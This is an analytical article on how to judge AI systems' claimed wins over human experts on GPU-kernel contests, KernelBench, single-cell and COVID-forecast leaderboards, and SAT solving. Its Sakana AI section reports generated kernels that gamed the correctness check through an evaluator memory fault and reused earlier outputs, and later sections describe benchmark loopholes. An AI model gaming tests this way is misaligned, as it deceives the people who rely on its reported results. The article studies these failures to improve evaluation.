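where r is the reference value and a and b are small constants. The tolerance also affects speed. If it is loose enough, a kernel can store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory traffic.

GPU contests often time a kernel on several input sizes and combine the n times into a geometric mean, (t₁ · t₂ · … · tₙ)^(1/n). If a kernel takes 100 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) on a small input and 10,000 µs on a large one, the geometric mean is 1,000 µs. Halving either time lowers the geometric mean to 707 µs. The ordinary average is 5,050 µs, and halving the time on the small input lowers it by only 0.5%.

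### Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer"

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, announced a system that writes CUDA kernels. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The system translated PyTorch code into CUDA, prompted several language models for faster versions and built on the best results.

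The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported much more modest typical results. It tested the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. On 186 tasks, the system's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34. On the 50 hardest tasks, which were whole neural networks, the median result ran at only 0.92 times the speed of code from PyTorch's automatic compiler, so a user could usually have got faster code by switching that compiler on.

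The speedups of 50 times or more came from particular operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix, for which Halfacree gives a factor of about 57. A gain that large can be genuine, because a diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal. Multiplying an N-by-N matrix by it takes N² multiplications if the program skips those zeros and N³ if it doesn't. But beating a baseline that doesn't skip them is a much smaller achievement than beating a specialist's kernel.

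Some of the other speedups were not real. Sakana AI had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them, and within two days it issued a correction. In its statement, quoted on the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited X user main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". A memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that another test showed a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana AI's code.

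Sakana AI knew before publication that its system could cheat, having thrown out some early results that reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. It closed that loophole, but others remained. The company apologised and promised a revised paper, and its chief executive, David Ha, gave Nikkei Asia a preliminary new figure. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha expected the gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times PyTorch's speed.

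In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. If 40 of the 200 tasks had such flaws, the average speedup on those 40 must have been about 9.7, enough to double the overall result.

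A few impossible results can multiply an average, but they distort a median much less. The 2025 announcement emphasised the most extreme results, which were the least reliable. The original median of 1.34 is fairly close to the corrected average, although different models wrote the kernels and the tasks differed slightly. Sakana AI has since replaced the announcement at its original web address with the revised abstract, which gives no overall speedup.

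### How KernelBench v0.1 changed the tests

*KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, originally checked a kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing the outputs with the reference. It measured speed as elapsed time relative to a baseline. The lab strengthened both the correctness check and the speed measurement in *KernelBench v0.1*.

The lab's largest change was to lengthen tasks that were too short. Starting any kernel takes a few microseconds, and dozens of the original tasks finished in little more than that. One simple operation took 13 µs on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. If 5 µs of that was starting time, a kernel that did the real work twice as fast would still take 9 µs in total, for an apparent speedup of only 1.4. The lab enlarged the inputs so that most tasks now take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The same operation now takes about 7 milliseconds,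 so starting time hardly affects the result.

Other tasks had outputs that barely depended on the inputs. For example, one asked for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a kernel can return the correct output without calculating the softmax. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 tasks for problems like this. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced a few, but kept some unusual ones that occur in real models.

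The new version can also draw test inputs from a mixture of distributions, including ones with extreme or strictly positive values. This can reveal numerical errors that inputs from the usual bell-shaped distribution miss. But the tasks still use the usual inputs by default, so a kernel with a passing result may not have been tested on the mixture.

The lab also recommends comparing every claimed time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 · 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. A kernel timed at less than 0.14 milliseconds therefore cannot have done the full calculation in that time. If PyTorch needs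 0.2 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is about 1.4 times, so anyone can reject a claimed tenfold speedup without running the code.

This check catches only impossible results. A kernel that skips part of the work and still takes 0.15 milliseconds would pass it. The lab warns that new loopholes appear after it closes old ones, and strongly advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel themselves.

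Later speedups on KernelBench have been closer to Sakana AI's corrected figure than to its original claim. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports correct kernels for all 250 tasks and an average speedup of 1.56x over PyTorch on the 100 simplest tasks. These comparisons are all with general-purpose software, so contests that specialists entered are better evidence of whether AI systems beat specialists.

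### TriMul on four kinds of GPU

GPU MODE, an open community of kernel programmers, runs such contests and has a separate leaderboard for each type of GPU. One task, TriMul, comes from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After the contest, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried TriMul with TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model while it searches.

| GPU | TTT-Discover | Best human | Reduction in time | Where the times come from |
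|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,198 µs | 4,531 µs | 51% | official leaderboard |
| H100 | 1,161 µs | 1,371 µs | 15% | official leaderboard |
| B200 | 914 µs | 1,039 µs | 12% | copy of the official set-up |
| MI300X | 1,556 µs | 2,516 µs | 38% | copy of the official set-up |

A server problem at GPU MODE prevented official submissions for NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X, so the researchers copied the official set-up, had the organisers check it, and timed each kernel ten times. On both GPUs, the confidence intervals for TTT-Discover and the best human are far apart, so TTT-Discover's leads are not due to timing noise. The researchers slightly overstate their results when they claim to improve on the best human by more than 15% on every GPU, because their B200 kernel takes 12% less time, which makes it 14% faster.

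The A100 result is the most striking because TTT-Discover timed its kernels only on H100s during the search, although the researchers later used A100s to choose which finished kernels to submit. Much of the A100 margin may be due to the lack of a standout human entry. The top two humans on that leaderboard were close together, at 4,531 and 4,918 µs, while on the H100 leaderboard the best human was far ahead of the second, at 1,371 µs against 2,368. The 15% lead on the H100 is therefore probably the better measure of how TTT-Discover compares with an outstanding specialist.

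The winning kernel's main advantage is fusion. The best human kernel for the H100 also fuses the early steps, but TTT-Discover's fuses the last three as well. TTT-Discover's kernel calls NVIDIA's standard library for the matrix multiplication, the largest calculation, so NVIDIA's engineers wrote the code for the heaviest arithmetic. Search was still needed, since the best of 25,600 kernels from the untrained model took 5,390 µs on the H100, slower than the fifth-best human kernel.

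### Why 1,203 and 1,161 are not a local and an official score

The paper also reports a slower H100 time of 1,203 µs for the full system's best kernel, in a table that tests which parts of TTT-Discover matter. The researchers measured that time with their own evaluator, but 1,203 µs and 1,161 µs are not necessarily the local and official scores of the same program.

The paper doesn't say that the local and official times belong to the same kernel. The table gives the best kernel from each run. For the leaderboard, the researchers took the 20 kernels with the best search scores, timed each three more times and submitted the one with the lowest average, which could easily differ from the one with the best single score. The 3.6% difference therefore can't be used to estimate how far local and official times diverge. If both times did belong to one kernel, the official time would be the better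 one, even though picking the best of many noisy local times should have the opposite effect.

The table also lists the best human's official time of 1,371 µs beside times from the local evaluator. TTT-Discover reached 1,329 µs in the local evaluation with a simpler rule for choosing which kernels to develop further. The two times come from different machines, so the 3% difference doesn't show that TTT-Discover beat the best human.

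In a later study, Jiang and colleagues ran TTT-Discover's released kernel on their own H100 and measured 1,262 µs, 8.7% slower than the official 1,161 µs. When they changed only the version of Triton, the software that translates the kernel into machine instructions, the time fell to 1,164 µs with the newest version they tried. Because the set-up alone can change the time this much, a 3% lead across two set-ups is meaningless. The official 15% lead is larger than either of these effects and comes from a single leaderboard.

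### A different best kernel on each machine

TTT-Discover did not win GPU MODE's other task, MLA-Decode, a step in running DeepSeek's language models. The contest used AMD's MI300X, but the researchers' cloud provider had none, so they timed kernels on an NVIDIA H200 during the search and hoped the results would carry over. The server problem again ruled out an official submission, so they rented three MI300X machines. On each machine, they timed every kernel ten times, including both the leading human kernels and their own.

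| Machine | Best human (95% interval) | TTT-Discover's best (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,654 µs (1,637–1,670) | 1,669 µs (1,649–1,689) |
| 2 | 1,689 µs (1,673–1,704) | 1,706 µs (1,686–1,726) |
| 3 | 1,669 µs (1,637–1,700) | 1,671 µs (1,646–1,697) |

TTT-Discover's best kernel was slower than the best human's on every machine, by between 3 and 18 µs. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the fair conclusion is that TTT-Discover came close to the top human but did not beat them. Its best kernel was also different on each machine. Reporting the best for each machine favours TTT-Discover, since a user would have to pick one kernel in advance.

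The human's kernel varied in running time by 35 µs across the three machines, about twice the largest difference between the human's and the AI system's times. Someone who timed TTT-Discover's kernel on the first machine and the human's on the second would have reported that the AI's kernel was 1% faster.

The programs that came this close contained little new kernel code and relied mainly on a particular configuration of PyTorch's automatic compiler. Versions that used Triton directly were slightly slower. Configuring the compiler is a legitimate and useful way to get a fast program, but it is weaker evidence of skill at writing kernels than the TriMul result.

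### One microsecond behind first place

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested their own system, Guidance-TTT, on the TriMul task. They report that its kernel took 1,129 µs on an H100, compared with 1,128 µs for the kernel in first place on GPU MODE's public leaderboard in August 2026. They measured both times themselves, using three runs per kernel, so neither is an official score.

The researchers' comparison leaves out the second- and third-place entries because they contain custom CUDA code, while Guidance-TTT was limited to Triton and PyTorch. The researchers state that the two entries broke no leaderboard rules. Excluding them makes sense for a comparison of Triton kernels, but a reader who sees only the first-place time may conclude that Guidance-TTT would have come second. Without times for the two excluded entries in the same set-up, its place could be anywhere from second to fourth.

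The leaderboard's first place isn't necessarily a human result either. Jiang and colleagues could not reliably determine whether some of the public entries were made with AI models, or which models were used. A "best human" time is easy to identify when a contest closes before AI systems enter, but on a leaderboard that stays open, someone has to find out how each leading entry was made.

The kernels' ranking also changes with the software version. The table shows the same unmodified kernels under three versions of Triton. K-Search is another AI system.

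| Kernel | Triton 3.3.1 | Triton 3.4.0 | Triton 3.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, first place | 1,128 µs | 1,112 µs | 1,062 µs |
| Guidance-TTT | 1,129 µs | 1,124 µs | 1,072 µs |
| K-Search | 1,131 µs | 1,169 µs | 1,154 µs |
| Leaderboard, fourth place | 1,163 µs | 1,166 µs | 1,175 µs |
| TTT-Discover | 1,262 µs | 1,229 µs | 1,164 µs |
| Leaderboard, fifth place | 1,278 µs | 1,293 µs | 1,131 µs |

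With the oldest version, K-Search is about as fast as Guidance-TTT and 12% faster than TTT-Discover. With the newest, it is 8% slower than Guidance-TTT and only 1% faster than TTT-Discover. The fifth-place kernel moves from last to third. Guidance-TTT stays close behind first place with every version, which is better evidence of its quality than the one-microsecond difference.

Even without a change of version, Guidance-TTT's kernel has three different times in the paper: 1,111 µs during the search, 1,129 µs in the main comparison and 1,215 µs in a separate round of measurements. The first increase is expected when a search picks the best of many noisy times. The second is too large to explain that way, and a kernel from a smaller version of the system also slowed down in the separate round, so the machine was probably slower that day. The lowest and highest times differ by 104 µs, or 9%,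 while the kernel's difference from first place is 1 µs.

Jiang and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison with K-Search by running the two kernels alternately on one machine, so that if the GPU warms up and slows down, both are affected. Alternating takes almost no extra effort and makes a small difference far more believable than timing each kernel separately does.

### Agents in the MLSys 2026 contest

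The clearest live results come from a 2026 contest at MLSys, a research conference on machine-learning systems. Entrants had to produce kernels for running language models on NVIDIA's B200. An AI agent directed all the work in the full-agent category, while people could guide the agent in the agent-assisted category.

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a University of Washington team won three awards in a field of 245 submissions. The team took first place in the full-agent category and second in the agent-assisted category of a track on linear attention, which lets a model relate the words in a text with less computation than standard attention. It also took third in the full-agent category of another track. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote all the kernel code without human edits, first in Triton and then in CUDA, and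 used NVIDIA's profiler to find what was slowing the kernels down.

In the assisted entry, a person mostly sent one-sentence messages, such as a suggestion to look at a certain hardware counter. The team describes this entry as placing behind the fully autonomous one. But the two entries placed in different categories, one first and the other second, so their ranks don't show which kernel was faster and are only weak evidence that human guidance was unhelpful.

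The awards are also weak evidence that agents beat specialists, because the organisers set the contest up for AI-generated kernels and the winners competed mainly against other people's agents. The production kernels from FlashInfer, a widely used library of kernels for language models, were one of the contest's baselines and would be a more relevant comparison. The awards do show that agents can complete such work without human code and win under an outside judge.

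People still contributed a good deal to the preparation. The Washington team's autonomous agent had a library of GPU advice. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) entered the same contest with a system that used human-written instructions for optimising kernels. Their software rejected kernels that failed to compile or gave wrong answers, and it imitated the official timing so that the agent would optimise for conditions similar to the final test.

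Imitation was necessary because entrants did not always have access to the official machines. They could test on the cloud service Modal, but according to MLSys (2026), those scores were "for reference only" because entrants could not lock the GPU's clock frequency there. A GPU changes its clock speed with temperature and power use, and a kernel limited by arithmetic runs about 12% faster at 1.9 gigahertz than at 1.7 with the same code. Every two weeks and at the end of the contest, the organisers took official times on bare-metal machines, which run one user's programs directly instead of sharing a computer through cloud software.

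Testing on a different model of GPU would have been even less reliable. AI-HPC's *Lecture 43*, a course page that discusses the contest, explains that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed changes between GPU generations, so a kernel that wins on an H100 may lose on a B200. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernels carried over well to other GPUs, but its MLA-Decode kernels fell just short.

However, the accuracy of official times depends on how well the organisers control their machines, so dedicated machines aren't always more accurate than the cloud. In another contest for NVIDIA's newest GPUs, GPU MODE's measurements on its own hardware became unreliable halfway through one task, according to the notes to its *KernelBot Competition Data*. GPU MODE opened a second leaderboard on Modal, a cloud service, and considers those times more trustworthy. It also asks readers to treat the B200 scores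 from a different set of tasks with extra caution because the measurements are "brittle".

### Reviewing and re-running the winners

Official leaderboards can also accept invalid entries, so a record time needs checks beyond the automatic ones. Three of GPU MODE's organisers gave TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel one of the most useful checks by reading its code. They concluded that the agent had correctly identified memory traffic as the bottleneck, and that its strategy resembled that of the best human kernels "but executed on better". Their review makes a scoring error an unlikely explanation for the lead, but confirming the exact margin requires running the kernels again.

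Reviewing kernels that nobody has reviewed before can change the results, because the fastest valid kernel may be much slower than the fastest recorded one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed kernels from Sakana AI's original archive. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that Sakana AI had marked as correct. If a review found that it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next-fastest, until one passed or none remained.

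Language models can help with reviews, but they have not yet been shown to be accurate enough to replace people. In the revised Sakana AI study, models judged kernels correctly about 82% of the time for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for wrong numerical results. The researchers tuned each reviewer on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The study used them to decide which kernels were worth testing on a GPU, a step where mistakes do little harm.

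Re-running a kernel is most informative when the baseline is re-run too. Suppose a kernel takes 100 µs and PyTorch takes 150 µs, a speedup of 1.5. If a newer PyTorch takes 120 µs, the speedup falls to 1.2 even though the kernel is as fast as before. The review of Sakana AI's archive compared the company's original speedups, measured with PyTorch 2.5.1, with speedups for new kernels measured against a much later version using a different timing method. The researchers acknowledge that software versions can affect the baseline, so small differences between the two sets of speedups should carry little weight.

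Numerical stability is harder to judge from a leaderboard. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel stores intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, which the contest's tolerance allows. The organisers accepted this but warned that it could cause instability in full workloads. The most common 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504, and it rounds ordinary values by up to about 0.05%. That error may be harmless in one operation, but a protein model applies TriMul repeatedly, and errors carry over from each layer to the next. Real proteins might also produce unusually large values that the contest's test inputs don't.

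The contest result is still fair, because human entrants could use the same tolerance. But to find out whether a biologist should install the kernel, someone would have to run the complete model with it and compare the predicted protein structures and total running time with those from the original code.

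## Scientific leaderboards: single-cell data and epidemic forecasts

Scientists also rank research software on public leaderboards, mainly to decide which programs to use. Two of these have become tests for AI systems. OpenProblems compares programs that analyse data from single cells, and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub compares forecasts of hospital admissions. In 2025, Google reported that an AI system had written software that beat the best human entries on both, but its researchers had done the scoring themselves. Google later submitted live forecasts, which provide a good check on the forecasting claim.

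### How OpenProblems scores a method

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts RNA molecules in individual cells to show which genes each cell is using. The data are noisy, and researchers have published more than 1,700 algorithms for analysing them. *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis* (Luecken, Gigante and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who benchmark their own methods tend to choose datasets and metrics that favour those methods. Four independent benchmarks of the same task used different datasets and metrics and recommended different methods.

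OpenProblems is meant to fix this by taking the scoring away from the developers. Anyone can submit code for a method, which the task's community leaders and the platform's team review. The platform then runs every method on every dataset in the cloud. It rescales each result so that a random baseline scores 0 and a perfect baseline scores 1, then averages the rescaled scores.

Google worked on a task called batch integration. Cells processed in different laboratories can look different just because the equipment differed, and a good method removes those differences while keeping the biological ones. Some metrics measure how well cells from different batches mix, and others measure how well distinct cell types stay apart. The task needs both kinds because a program that made all cells identical would remove the biological differences along with the batch differences. OpenProblems' *Benchmarks*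 page lists 18 methods, six datasets and 13 metrics for this task.

### How Google's system searches

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). In ERA's search, a language model rewrites a program, the system runs and scores the new version, and a formula picks the program to rewrite next. Unlike TTT-Discover, ERA leaves the language model unchanged.

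The formula works much like TTT-Discover's, with a bonus for programs the search has explored little. But ERA adds the bonus to a program's rank instead of its raw score, so the same settings can work for very different tasks. In a search with 100 programs, for example, the bonus can lift a program with no descendants above one that has 18 descendants and ranks up to about nine places higher.

The researchers also put research ideas into the prompts. Some were summaries of published methods, some combined two methods, and others came from Google's AI research tools.

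ERA's developers designed the system using 16 Kaggle practice competitions and submitted the resulting programs to Kaggle for scoring. They ran the tests on single-cell data and COVID-19 forecasts themselves.

### Forty methods that beat the single-cell leaderboard

ERA developed its batch-integration programs on a separate human dataset. It used 20,000 cells to guide each search and another 20,000 to choose between repeated searches. Aygün and colleagues then tested 87 methods on the six OpenProblems datasets, which contain about 1.7 million cells. Forty beat every published method on the leaderboard, and the best improved on the leading one by 14%.

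The researchers calculated these scores themselves and describe no submission to OpenProblems. They downloaded the platform's data and results and applied its formula, averaging 78 measurements (13 metrics on six datasets). The design is still careful, because they used the real test datasets and ERA had chosen its programs on other data. The selection effect therefore cannot explain why nearly half the methods beat the old record, though it may have inflated the 14%, which is the best of 87 results.

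Of the forty methods, 29 combine pairs drawn from the same 11 methods, so the forty are not all separate discoveries. The best one mainly joins two published ideas. It first applies ComBat, which removes overall differences between batches, and then BBKNN, which links each cell to similar cells in every batch. The published version of BBKNN also improved when the researchers added the ComBat step.

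ComBat was also the leading published method, but its developers wrote it in 2007 for an older technology, while ERA had the code for the evaluation metrics in its prompts. Aygün and colleagues also tuned the settings of the published methods, and ERA's versions still did better. But the old record came from general-purpose software, so beating it is different from beating people who were competing for first place on this leaderboard.

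The underlying model also matters. In a smaller experiment on the development data, ERA scored 0.655 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the main results, and 0.667 with GPT-5. The best of 1,000 independent programs from GPT-5, written without ERA's tree search, scored slightly higher, at 0.674. On a flu forecasting task, however, the tree search beat independent attempts with all five models tested.

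In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026), an anonymous referee accepted that ERA had improved scores on the metric but called most of the gains minimal and the largest one modest. The referee also questioned the metric. The benchmark's cell-type labels come partly from clusters that other models produced, so they are not a clear ground truth. When the batches are different patients, some of the differences between them are probably real biology, so a method could raise its score by removing something a biologist wants to study.

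### How the Forecast Hub scores uncertainty

The Forecast Hub has a firmer ground truth, because hospitals eventually report how many patients they admitted. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates the hub. Each week, dozens of teams submit forecasts of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The hub combines these into an ensemble forecast, which has usually been hard for any single team to beat because the teams' errors partly cancel out.

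A forecast consists of a median and 11 intervals of different widths. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 1,600 admissions nationally for the week ending 18 April 2026, with a 95% interval from 910 to 3,000. If an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · d,

where d is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. The 95% interval above scores 2,090 if the outcome is anywhere inside it. If there are 3,100 admissions, the score rises to 2,090 + 40 · 100 = 6,090. Lower is better, so a team loses points both for vague forecasts and for overconfident ones. The Weighted Interval Score (WIS) combines the scores of all 11 intervals with the error of the median, giving the widest intervals the least weight.

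Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024–25 season after the season had ended. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for a program that did well on the previous six weeks, then used it to forecast. The resulting model, Google Retrospective, had an average WIS of 25.9, 11% better than the official ensemble's 29.1.

The better-known claim, that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble, comes from a separate experiment with only three forecast dates in April 2025. Because each forecast covers four weeks, the three dates together cover only six weeks of admissions. Another referee pointed out that the official ensemble beat Google Retrospective in this short test, the reverse of the full-season result. The referee also warned that during some periods a model can score very well by predicting a low, constant number with little uncertainty. Three dates are too few to show that any of the 14 models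 would stay ahead of the ensemble for a whole season.

### Forecasting with corrected data

Both experiments used data as they stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers, so live forecasters work with less accurate data. For example, a state might first report 60 admissions for a week and later correct this to 100. A live forecaster may take the 60 for the start of a decline. Retrospective tests use the corrected figure, which makes forecasting much easier. Aygün and colleagues mention in their methods that they ignored such differences.

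Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much this mattered. Using forecasts shared by Google's researchers, they grouped 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest available figure later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means Google's model did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
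|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | | 0.89 |

Where the data were barely corrected, the two forecasts were equally good. Nine cases with very large corrections produced 20% of Google's total advantage, and forecasts for one date, 28 December 2024, produced 28%. Reporting is especially unreliable around the holidays.

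Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually the entire gain. The table shows that leakage explains much of it, but the exact share is less certain. Google's model was still 8% better when the latest figure changed by only 1–5%. Corrections to earlier weeks may explain that lead, or the model may have had a small real advantage. But the official forecasters had to allow for possible corrections every week, so even the equal scores in the first row may make Google's model look better than it is. A better test would repeat ERA's whole search with the data that were available each week, which have been archived.

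The mistake is easy to miss because ERA did not train on the weeks it was forecasting, but its inputs still included information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast.

### A season of live forecasts

Google began submitting flu forecasts to CDC in November 2025 and joined the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus, late that year. The flu forecasts that CDC (2026) published in February include those from Google's model. Google submitted its forecasts live, so its researchers could not have used later corrections.

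*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's forecasts consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three viruses. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for each virus.

| | Retrospective test | Live forecasts |
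|---|---|---|
| Season | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
| Viruses | COVID-19 | flu, COVID-19 and RSV |
| Data | corrected, as of 1 May 2025 | available at the time |
| Google's entry | one selected program per period | ensemble of generated programs |
| Scale of the WIS | admissions | logarithm of admissions |
| Result against CDC's ensemble | 11% better overall, equal where data barely changed | matched or better |

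The live season is much stronger evidence that Google's approach can compete with experts, but it doesn't confirm the original 11%, because Google had replaced its single selected program with an ensemble, which probably made the forecasts more stable, and the scoring had moved to a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, large states dominate the average, while on a logarithmic scale a forecast of 110 for 100 admissions counts the same as 1,100 for 1,000. Bracher and Funk add that models' relative performance can vary greatly over time, so a good result in one season may not be repeated in the next.

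The live rankings are not fully independent either. Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on the project. He also co-wrote the study by Martinson and colleagues. This is a minor concern for forecasts submitted before anyone knew the outcome, because other researchers can rescore them.

The RSV result is less certain. Google Research wrote in April that RSV had no public leaderboard and that it had relied on an internal analysis, but in May Dorfman and Brenner referred to public leaderboards for all three viruses. The RSV ensemble may also be easier to beat. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) cautions that individual models can outperform an ensemble, especially one built from few models.

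Ranking first on WIS doesn't show how much a model improves CDC's ensemble forecast. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that forecasters should value independent errors as well as accuracy. Averaging ten equally accurate forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 45% if the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. A slightly less accurate model with unusual errors can therefore improve the ensemble more than a better model whose errors are similar to the others'. Many of ERA's best retrospective models combined methods that hub teams already used, so their errors may have been similar to those teams' errors. Martinson and colleagues describe the live models as methodologically diverse, which would help. Researchers could measure the live models' value to CDC by comparing the official ensemble's accuracy with and without Google's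 forecasts.

### TTT-Discover and single-cell denoising

TTT-Discover, which also worked on AtCoder contests and GPU code, attempted another OpenProblems task, denoising. Sequencing misses many of the RNA molecules in a cell, so a gene that the cell uses can show a count of zero. A denoising program estimates what the counts should have been.

Nobody knows the true counts, so the benchmark randomly divides the detected molecules into two parts. It gives the program one part and compares the program's output with the other, using two metrics. The first is the mean squared error after a logarithmic transformation. The second is the Poisson negative log-likelihood, which measures how plausible the hidden counts would be if the program's estimates were right. The benchmark rescales both metrics so that higher is better, then averages them to get the final score.

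Yuksekgonul and colleagues started the search from MAGIC, a popular method that smooths each cell's data using similar cells. The search used only pancreas data and rewarded a lower squared error, as long as the Poisson result stayed within set limits. The researchers then tested the final program on blood cells and on mouse lung cells.

| Method | Blood: score | Blood: squared error | Lung: score | Lung: squared error |
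|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, standard order of steps | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| MAGIC, reversed normalisation | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Best of 25,600 separate attempts | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The improvement carried over to two tissues not used in the search, so the program had not simply adapted to the pancreas data. But almost all of it came from the squared error, the metric that the search had optimised. TTT-Discover and the better version of MAGIC have identical Poisson results to two decimal places. Since the overall score averages the two metrics, its rise from 0.64 to 0.71 means that the squared-error part rose by about 0.14. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added steps directly optimise the benchmark metric.

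Reversing MAGIC's normalisation, a change in how the program prepares the data, raises its score by 0.22 to 0.24, more than twice TTT-Discover's gain over MAGIC with this change. OpenEvolve, which searched with the same model but did not train it, came within 0.02 of TTT-Discover, so the training added little here.

There was also less human competition than in the programming contests. OpenProblems lists only five methods for denoising, and four of the five existing entries in the researchers' comparison are versions of MAGIC. Beating them shows that the program improves on a widely used method, but not that it would beat specialists trying to maximise the same score.

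Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, so their scores of 0.71 and 0.73 are not an official placement. To get one, they would have to submit the program to OpenProblems, pass its code review and let the platform run it the same way as the other methods. That run could show that the scores depend on particular software or on how the molecules were randomly divided, though the gain is large enough that it would probably survive.

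Even an official first place would not settle whether the program is useful for biology. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the program for the researchers, found the change simple and consistent with how MAGIC works. But he cautioned that better metrics may not bring new biological insights and called for comparisons on biologically relevant tasks. In their disclaimer, the researchers similarly describe benchmark metrics as "inherently incomplete" and no guarantee of validity in later analyses.

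Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for TTT-Discover's program. It matters because smoothing makes similar cells more alike, which removes noise but can also blur a rare cell type into its neighbours or make two genes seem to vary together when they don't. Because rare cells are few, the average error could improve even if the program hides them. To test for this, biologists could sequence some cells deeply, discard most of the molecules and denoise what remains. They could then check whether the program recovers the rare cell types and gene differences visible in the full data.

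## Comparisons with published human software outside a live contest

Most software never enters a contest, so developers who want to show that an AI system beats human experts often compare its programs with the best ones people have published. The developers then choose the human programs, the test problems and the machines. In logic and optimisation, anyone can check a program's answers, so these choices can't make a wrong answer look right, but they still matter for claims about speed or general skill.

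### SATLUTION and the 2025 SAT Competition

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. For "(x or y) and (not-x or y)", setting y to true is enough. If no values work, the solver has to prove that none exist. Engineers turn many practical problems, such as verifying software and computer chips, into these formulas. Developers have entered their solvers in the SAT Competition since 2002.

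The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, an average running time in which lower is better. A solver has 5,000 seconds per problem, and each failure counts as 10,000. A solver that takes 10 seconds on one problem and 3,000 on another, and fails on a third, scores (10 + 3,000 + 10,000)/3, or about 4,337. Halving its time on the second problem would lower the score by 500, while solving the third in 4,900 seconds would lower it by 1,700. Solvers therefore gain most from solving problems that they could not solve before.

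*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presented SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude rewrite a whole solver of tens of thousands of lines. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, they planned and made a change, and the system checked that the new version still gave correct answers. A cluster of 800 processor nodes then ran it on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour. The agents saw how many problems it had solved within various times but received the PAR-2 score only after round 33, because the researchers wanted better solvers rather than tricks for improving one score.

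The 2025 competition problems were the held-out test set, and the agents received no results on them. The table shows how many each solver solved.

| Solver | Official competition | Researchers' own machines |
|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 327 | 334 |
| kissat-public, second in 2025 | 321 | 331 |
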